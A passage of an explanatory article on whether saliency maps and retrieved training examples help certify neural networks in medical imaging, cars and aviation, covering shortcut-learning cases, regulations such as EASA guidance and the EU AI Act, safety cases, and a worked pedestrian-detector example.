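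In 2021, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee found a similar problem with networks that detect COVID-19 from X-rays. The X-rays of infected and healthy patients came from different collections, so anything that distinguished the collections also predicted the label. Saliency maps highlighted parts of the lungs, but also the edges of the image and the letters that mark the left or right side of the body. The networks did much worse on X-rays from other hospitals.

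Accuracy tests and saliency maps complement each other. A drop in accuracy at a new hospital shows that the network doesn't transfer, but the reason could be a shortcut, different patients or a different scanner. A saliency map can suggest which part of the image to erase in a follow-up test.

### Displays in products on the market

Doctors already use products with each kind of display. Lunit INSIGHT CXR, from the South Korean company Lunit, marks suspicious areas of a chest X-ray with a heatmap and gives each finding a score. Software from the Austrian company contextflow retrieves similar cases for a radiologist reading a lung CT scan.

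As with SimplEx, the library of reference cases doesn't have to contain the network's training images, and the search ranks cases by similarity. Unless the manufacturer documents otherwise, the doctor shouldn't treat the retrieved cases as the reason for the network's output, but she can still use them as reference examples and compare them herself.

RCR Wireless News reports that Keysight, a maker of test equipment, launched its AI Software Integrity Builder at the CES trade show in 2026. The tool is for developers working on cars, rail and industrial automation, among other fields. According to Keysight, it finds gaps and biases in the training data, gives insight into how a model reaches its decisions and compares the model's behaviour in the laboratory and in use.

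The article doesn't name a fault that the software found or a customer who changed a product because of it, and most of the claims come from the company. The launch suggests that manufacturers want such tools, but it isn't evidence that the tools work. It is hard to find detailed public accounts from aviation, rail and industry that are comparable to the work on HUDD.

### The faults that nobody reports

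Case reports can show that a display sometimes helps to find a fault, but not how often. Suppose 50 teams each have a network that relies on a hidden shortcut, and saliency maps reveal it to five of them. If those five publish and the other 45 never discover the shortcut, every published case is a success, although the maps failed for 90% of the teams. The literature could look much the same if the maps had worked for 45 teams and only five of them had published.

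Manufacturers have reasons not to disclose the faults they find. In the SMIRK project, the industrial partners were very reluctant to be named anywhere that might suggest liability. Borg and colleagues report that legal discussions can stop such projects completely. They removed most details of which partner had contributed what, and added a warning that SMIRK is only for simulators. If companies are this cautious about a simulated car, they are unlikely to publish the shortcuts they discover in the neural networks of real cars.

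The published faults are also unusually easy to recognise. When a saliency map highlights a puddle, a metal marker or a letter in the corner, anyone can see that it has nothing to do with the diagnosis or the cyclist. If the network relies on slight blur or the brightness of the whole image, the map highlights no such obvious object. A reader who knows only the published cases will therefore overestimate how many shortcuts a map can reveal.

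Most reports also omit false leads, although the underpass study describes hot spots on the wall that the researchers couldn't explain. A developer who has to investigate twenty such spots for every real fault may find more faults by testing the product at another hospital or in another country instead.

Even a successful case doesn't show that the display was necessary. Zech and colleagues could tell from their network's scores at the third hospital, without any map, that it didn't transfer. For HUDD, only the comparison revealed that random choice produced most of the improvement.

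A manufacturer can collect better evidence about its own process. It can record every suspicion that a display raises, the test that followed, the result and the hours spent. It can add faults found later and check whether the displays had shown any sign of them. It can also have an employee plant shortcuts without telling the team, and see how many the team finds. Missing six of ten would reveal a weakness in the manufacturer's process that published successes could not.

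## Standards, regulators and the safety case

A manufacturer also has to convince people outside the company, who usually can't rerun its tests and may never see its training data. None of the laws, standards and guidance described below requires a saliency map or a list of training examples. They differ in who should receive an explanation and what the manufacturer has to document.

### Aviation

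Detailed guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) defines explainability as the ability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information on how an application produces its results, in the right detail and at the right time. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, compares this guidance with the American approach. It mentions heatmaps as one technique for vision systems, alongside more interpretable network designs and rules extracted from a network. It doesn't mention retrieving training examples, but EASA wants manufacturers to document how each version of a network was produced, from the raw data to the deployed model.

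According to *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for assisting Air Traffic Controllers* (2026), EASA has three audiences in mind: developers, end users such as controllers, and the people responsible for governance and maintenance after operation.

EASA's AI guidance is not law. EASA published Issue 2 of its concept paper on AI in March 2024 and a proposed Issue 03 in June 2026, and accepted comments on the new issue until 12 August (EASA, 2026). Issue 03 adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and systems that work with little or no human involvement. EASA formally proposed rules in a separate document, NPA 2025-07. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) describes it as the first part of a two-stage proposal. In a September 2026 paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) still presented both Issue 03 and the NPA as proposals. It asked only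 that the level of explanation suit the safety and operational context.

In the same paper, EASA wants an organisation to qualify an AI-based tool, i.e. to show that it works reliably enough for the purpose, if the organisation relies on the tool's output in a safety-related activity and nobody checks that output independently. This principle could also apply to the explanation displays. A manufacturer that used saliency maps only to choose images for further tests would have little to prove about the software that draws them. If it submitted the maps as evidence, an assessor could ask for proof that the software works.

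Even an excellent explanation won't yet get a neural network approved for the most critical aviation functions. Aviation grades equipment from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to level E, where it has no effect on safety. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will initially reject networks at levels A and B. Two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, are writing a joint standard, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe, and its first issue will go no higher than level C. Their presentation of the seventh draft, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), also lists human factors as out of scope, so the standard won't cover whether a pilot understands a heatmap. The committee hoped to publish the standard in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December.

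The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is more interested in the finished network than in the process that produced it. It wants evidence on six characteristics, including expected error, completeness of the data, and sensitivity, which the plain gradient measures. The calculation behind a saliency map could therefore supply evidence, but as a number to compare with a limit rather than as a picture. Collins Aerospace has already agreed with the FAA on how to certify a small network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. The company began by submitting a description of the network and its intended use, the training data and procedure, and the test results.

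### Cars and medical devices

The most specific document for cars is ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), which covers AI in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO uses to publish quickly before a full standard exists, and it is voluntary unless a contract or regulation requires it. Manufacturers who follow it build an assurance argument for the AI system, and may need to consider explainability among other properties, such as robustness and the ability to generalise.

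ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) is a technical report on functional safety and AI in all industries, so it contains no requirements. It sorts AI technology into three classes. Developers can apply existing safety standards to Class I. Those standards leave gaps in Class II that other known methods can fill, while no known methods are sufficient for Class III. A manufacturer who wants to place a deep network in Class II has to name methods that compensate for having parameters people cannot interpret, and could propose feature attributions as one of them.

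The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices. In its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled device software, it recommends that manufacturers describe the model, the data, the performance in different patient groups and what the user sees. FDA guidance is not binding, even when final. But a heatmap shown to a doctor is part of the user interface, so the device's manufacturer should expect questions about it from the FDA.

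Under American law, some software that advises clinicians doesn't count as a medical device if the clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations. Congress excluded software that analyses medical images from this exemption, so even a perfect saliency map can't exempt an X-ray network from FDA regulation.

Article 13 of the EU's AI Act, which is binding, requires providers of high-risk systems to make them transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output. The instructions must also describe any capability the system has to help explain its output. Under Article 14, the people who oversee the system must be able to interpret its output correctly, taking into account the interpretation tools available, and must remain aware of automation bias. Annex IV lists the required technical documentation, including the main design choices and the origin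 and characteristics of the training data. None of these provisions mentions showing training examples or salient input features. A provider might be able to comply by giving users clear instructions about when the output is unreliable, and these could help users more than a heatmap they trust too readily.

As adopted in 2024, the Act applies these articles directly to many medical devices but not to cars and aircraft. For those, EU lawmakers must take the requirements into account when they write new rules under the existing vehicle and aviation laws. EASA responded with NPA 2025-07. The EU has also postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The later of the two new dates, 2 August 2028, applies to AI inside regulated products, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

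### Test data as requirements, training data as design

Conventional aviation software follows a standard called DO-178C, which requires engineers to trace every requirement to the code that implements it, and every piece of code to a requirement. If a requirement is "brake when a collision is less than four seconds away", a reviewer can find the line that compares the time to collision with four seconds. She can also find lines that don't trace to any requirement and may do something nobody asked for.

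A neural network has no such lines, and its individual parameters don't correspond to requirements. SAE International and EUROCAE identify the real difficulty, which is that a machine produces the low-level design and nobody can trace it directly to what the product is supposed to do. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) attributes the problem partly to networks not being deterministic. This is a poor reason, because a network with fixed parameters can give the same output every time it receives the same image.

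Engineers at DENSO, the car-parts supplier, proposed a substitute. Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae (2019), in *Engineering problems in machine learning systems*, treat the test data as the requirements specification and the training data as the design specification. The process has three steps:

1. The developer and the customer agree on the conditions in which the network will work, how common each condition is, and how well the network must perform in each. They then collect test data to match.
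2. The developer designs the training data so that the trained network meets those targets. Nobody can design the parameters, but people can choose what the network learns from.
3. The developer runs the network on the test data and separately checks properties that test data can't measure, such as robustness and interpretability.

*Open Problems in Engineering and Quality Assurance of Safety Critical Machine Learning* (Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae, 2018) gives an example of a specification for test data and recognition rates. Fine days make up 40% of the test data, fine nights 30%, rainy days 20% and rainy nights 10%. The network must recognise 90% of pedestrians on fine days, when there are many of them, and 85% on rainy nights. These figures only illustrate the format, since no carmaker could accept a network that misses one pedestrian in ten.

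The proposal makes developers decide what data they want before they collect it. Ordinarily, they collect one large set and split it at random into training and test data. If that set contains no rainy nights, the test data won't contain any either, so testing won't reveal the gap.

Test data are a weaker specification than a written requirement. "Detect every pedestrian within 40 metres" applies to every pedestrian in that range, while a test set includes only a sample. To show with 95% confidence that a network misses fewer than one pedestrian in 100,000, the developer would need to test it on about 300,000 independent images without a single miss. If she keeps adding training images until the network passes, she is fitting it to the test set, and its performance on that set no longer predicts its performance on the road. She then needs another test set that she hasn't looked at.

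### Where the likeness to traceability fails

If the training data are the design, retrieving training examples looks like tracing an output back to the design. A developer could make the resemblance quite close by tagging every training frame with the requirement it was collected for. Suppose 2,000 of 100,000 frames are tagged "children at night", and software retrieves the 20 most influential frames for each test image of a child at night. Picking 20 frames at random would return 0.4 tagged frames on average. If the retrieved sets average 9, the tagged frames seem to be influencing the outputs they were collected to influence. If they average 0.5, the network may have learned about children mainly from images of adults, and the developer should find out why.

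She can also follow the links from training frames to test images. When she finds a training frame with a wrong label, she can look for the test images it influenced most and repeat those tests first. Engineers use conventional traceability in the same way to decide what to retest after a change.

But tracing training frames to requirements doesn't reveal unintended functions. A frame collected to teach the network to recognise children at night may also show a crossing, and the network may learn to rely on the crossing. Every frame could have a valid tag linking it to a requirement, and a reviewer would still see no sign of this shortcut. In conventional software, a hidden function like this would usually need its own code.

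The links between training examples and predictions are also estimates. An engineer records a conventional traceability link when she writes the code, and a colleague can check it by reading the two items it connects. Influence scores depend on the method and on chance, so a new random seed can reorder the whole list of examples. Deleting the most influential of forty near-identical frames also changes almost nothing, whereas deleting the code for a function removes that function.

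*Structural coverage*, the share of the code that tests have run, is another measure from conventional software that fails for a similar reason. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that a single test can give 100% coverage of a neural network, because every input exercises all its neurons to some degree. Nearly every training example likewise affects nearly every parameter, so only the strength of the effect is informative.

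Training is partly random, so the same training data can produce different networks, whereas two programmers who implement the same complete design should produce programs that behave alike. Kuwajima and colleagues therefore describe the training data as only an indirect part of the design specification and include the training settings in the specification too. A manufacturer can present retrieved training examples as a debugging aid, but shouldn't claim that they meet the traceability requirements of DO-178C.

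### AMLAS and the dispute over explanations as evidence

*AMLAS*, which Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York published in 2021, is a method for building the safety case of a machine-learning component. Borg and colleagues used it for SMIRK. It has six stages:

1. Define the component's role and the safety requirements that the wider system places on it.
2. Turn these into requirements for the network, such as a maximum rate of missed pedestrians.
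3. Specify and collect the data, and keep the verification data separate from the data used in development.
4. Train the network and justify the design choices.
5. Verify the network against its requirements.
6. Integrate it into the product and test it there.

Each stage of AMLAS produces evidence and an argument that connects the evidence to a claim. The verification stage relies on tests and formal proofs. AMLAS doesn't require saliency maps or retrieved examples, but a developer can include them wherever they support a claim. Ward and Habli published an argument pattern for this purpose in 2020, which *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) cites. The pattern requires the developer to give reasons why the explanation method suits the audience, the setting and the time available.

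Researchers disagree about how useful such evidence is. Jia, McDermid and colleagues, also at York, used feature attributions in a safety argument for a system that advises on taking patients off mechanical ventilation. In *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2022), they conclude that explanations are valuable but not sufficient. *Explainable AI* (2026) goes further, presenting explainability as a possible route to certification. It compares attributions to structural inspection because attributions can reveal whether a system relies on physically meaningful features.

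Before engineers rely on a method for finding cracks in aircraft parts, they test it on parts with known cracks and measure how often it finds a crack of a given size. An inspection that finds nothing is reassuring only because they know this rate. Hardly any manufacturer could say how often its saliency maps reveal a known fault in a model, and experiments with planted shortcuts suggest that the rate would be low for faults such as relying on blur in an image.

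In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argue instead that current explanation methods can't reassure a doctor or patient about an individual decision, and that thorough validation is a better way to establish safety. SAE International and EUROCAE's draft standard is closer to this position, since the committee describes its approach as performance-based.

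Both sides could accept that a suspicious display is useful, because an engineer can confirm the fault with an experiment. They disagree about displays that look fine. Such a display supports a safety claim only if someone has measured how often the display looks wrong when the fault is present.

### Using a readable model instead

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, rejects the whole approach for high-stakes decisions. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she argues that developers should build models that people can read. Her main arguments are these:

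- An explanation can't be completely faithful to a black box. If it were, it would equal the model, and nobody would need the black box. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in the other 10%, and users can't tell which cases those are.
- A saliency map shows where a network looked but not what it did with what it saw. Rudin gives the example of a photograph of a husky, for which the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look nearly the same.
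- Readable models often predict just as well, at least for tables of data with meaningful columns. Where many different models are about equally accurate, one of them is likely to be simple.

The argument for simple models is strongest for tabular data. A hospital that predicts readmission from a few dozen measurements should try a short list of rules or a points-based score before it considers a neural network. If the simple model is as accurate, there is little reason to use a neural network and then explain it.

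Camera images are harder, because a single pixel means nothing on its own and nobody has written a short list of rules that recognises pedestrians. For images, Rudin proposes ProtoPNet, which she helped to develop. If its accuracy gap of up to 3 percentage points on car models also applied to pedestrians, it could miss up to 4% of them where an ordinary network missed 1%. A regulator could hardly accept up to four times as many missed pedestrians in exchange for a better explanation.

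ProtoPNet is also harder to interpret than it looks. It compares image patches using a deep network's embedding, and people can't see what makes two patches close in that embedding. *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (Hoffmann et al., 2021) showed that image compression that people barely notice can change which prototypes match. A doctor who sees two similar patches side by side may therefore be wrong about why the network matched them.

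In a braking system, Rudin's advice to use interpretable models is easier to follow in the components around the neural network than in the network itself. Kuwajima and colleagues recommended in 2018 that developers surround a network with rule-based safeguards and redundant components. The network is then needed only for tasks that rules can't do. Engineers can read a rule that compares the time to collision with four seconds and trace it to a requirement.

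### A worked example: the crossing markings

Suppose a carmaker has trained a pedestrian detector mostly on images of people at zebra crossings. An assessor worries that it detects the white stripes rather than the people. The carmaker wants its safety case to claim that, at marked crossings, the detector responds to the pedestrian and not to the crossing markings.

The claim has to be precise enough that it could be shown to be false. The table shows the outputs of four possible detectors, where 1 means that the detector reports a pedestrian.

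| Image | Uses the person | Uses the markings | Needs either | Needs both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person and markings | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Person only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Markings only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the first detector satisfies the claim. All four behave identically on ordinary images of empty roads and of people at crossings, so high accuracy on such images can't distinguish them. The carmaker needs evidence from the two middle rows.

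**Saliency maps.** The carmaker draws 1,000 correct detections at random from recordings of different crossings and computes a map for each. A reviewer calls a map suspicious if more than a fifth of the positive attribution lies on the markings. She finds no suspicious maps. If a share *p* of all maps were suspicious, the probability of seeing none in 1,000 would be (1 − *p*)<sup>1000</sup>. The largest *p* that is still compatible with this result at 95% confidence satisfies

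$$(1-p)^{1000} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/1000} \approx 0.003$$

The carmaker can therefore say that fewer than about 0.3% of such maps are suspicious. It can't say that the detector relies on the markings in fewer than 0.3% of cases. Let *r* be the share of detections that rely on the markings, and *s* the probability that the map of such a detection looks suspicious. Then

$$r \le \frac{0.003}{s}$$

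If maps reveal the fault half the time, *r* is below 0.6%. If they reveal it a tenth of the time, *r* could be as high as 3%. If they never reveal it, the 1,000 maps put no limit on *r*. To estimate *s*, the carmaker could train detectors to rely on markings, mix their maps with the others and count how many the reviewer notices. Occlusion maps would miss the fault in a detector that needs only one of two features, as in the earlier case of the person and the shadow, so *s* could be close to 0.

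The calculation also requires independent images. A thousand consecutive video frames of one crossing would count as little more than one.

**Retrieved training examples.** For 200 of the detections, software retrieves the 20 most influential training frames. Crossing markings appear in 96% of these frames, but they also appear in 95% of all training frames with a pedestrian, so either a sound detector or a faulty one would be expected to produce similar lists. The lists show that the training data rarely separate people from crossings. The carmaker responds by collecting more images of people away from crossings and of empty crossings, then retrains the detector. It could have found the same gap by counting if it had recorded which frames contain markings, so retrieval is more useful for features that nobody thought to record.

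The carmaker takes 1,000 new test images in which the retrained detector recognises people at crossings, paints over the stripes with matching asphalt and runs the detector again. In 4 images the score falls below the braking threshold, so with 95% confidence the true rate of such failures is below about 0.9%. As a control, the carmaker repaints equally large areas of plain road in the same images, and 3 scores fall below the threshold. The few failures therefore probably come from the editing and not from the missing stripes.

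This edit rules out a detector that usually needs the markings, either alone or together with the person. It doesn't rule out one that reports a pedestrian when either is present, which would pass this test but brake for empty crossings. For the third row of the table, the carmaker needs images with markings and no person, which it can get without editing by photographing empty crossings. Suppose the detector reports no pedestrian in 1,000 of them, which puts the rate of false detections below 0.3%. A car that passes 20 empty crossings a day could still falsely detect a pedestrian about every 17 days. The carmaker therefore needs many more images, or other parts of the system that prevent false braking. In a design like SMIRK, the radar would have to report an object before the car could brake.

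In the safety case, the edited images and the empty crossings support the claim directly, while the maps and retrieved frames explain why the carmaker chose these tests and changed the data. If an assessor removed all the maps, the claim would be about as well supported as before, but it would fail without the empty crossings. The results of these tests don't help with a shortcut that nobody suspected, such as relying on the high-visibility vests of school crossing guards.

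### What the manufacturer has to keep

All of this evidence applies to only one version of the detector. Kuwajima and colleagues want developers to record at least the structure of the model, the training data and the training settings, including the initial parameters and random seeds, so that they can repeat the training. To use MAGIC, a manufacturer would also need the exact order of the examples and the versions of all software. It should also keep the network that runs in the product, because engineers often compress a network before they install it, and the compressed version can give a different score or map. EASA wants manufacturers to document such conversions and show that they don't degrade the network's behaviour.

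Storage is rarely the obstacle for a small product. An uncompressed colour image of SMIRK's size takes about 1.1 MB, so 100,000 take about 110 GB, and a network with 10 million parameters takes 40 MB. Storage costs do matter for a carmaker that trains on millions of video clips.

The manufacturer also needs the input, because a saliency map cannot be computed from a log entry such as "pedestrian, 0.91" without the camera image. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA's guidance covers data recording for monitoring, continuous safety assessment and accident investigation. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, and providers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months and the technical documentation for ten years.

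The Act requires providers to document the training data but doesn't explicitly require them to keep every image for those ten years. Market surveillance authorities can still demand access to the training data where they need it.

Privacy law can conflict with the need to keep training data. Street scenes show faces and number plates, and X-rays are health data. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, companies may keep personal data only as long as they need them, and people can in some cases demand deletion. If a pedestrian has a frame of herself deleted, the network has still learned from it, but a search of the remaining data will return the next-best frames without any sign that one is missing. A manufacturer should at least record the deletion, the reason for it, and which versions of the network had trained on the frame.

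If developers blur faces after training, the stored frame is no longer the one the network learned from, so its gradient and any heatmap over it can change. Developers can avoid this by blurring the faces before training, if the network performs well enough on blurred images. For examples shown to doctors, a manufacturer can compile a separate library of cases from patients who agreed to this use.

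When a product uses a pre-trained network, the manufacturer's own records, however complete, cannot trace everything the network learned to its source. Many developers start with a network that another company has trained on a huge collection of images and then continue training it on their own data. The influence methods can score only the examples that the manufacturer holds. If the detector learned from the original collection to associate stripes with people, the software will still rank the manufacturer's frames and present the top 20 as supporting examples, with no indication that the association came from other data.

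To test for this, the manufacturer can remove all frames with crossings from its own data, repeat its part of the training and check whether the detector still responds to empty crossings. If it does, the association may well come from the original network. The manufacturer can then collect counterexamples or choose another starting network, but it can't identify the images that caused the association.

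Annex IV of the AI Act requires providers to document how they used pre-trained systems from third parties. Article 25 requires many suppliers of components for high-risk systems to provide necessary information and technical access under a written agreement. A carmaker could use a similar contract to have its supplier keep the original data and run attributions on request. A carmaker that downloads a network from the internet usually has no supplier to ask, but it can still run the tests with edited images and empty crossings, because they require only the detector.
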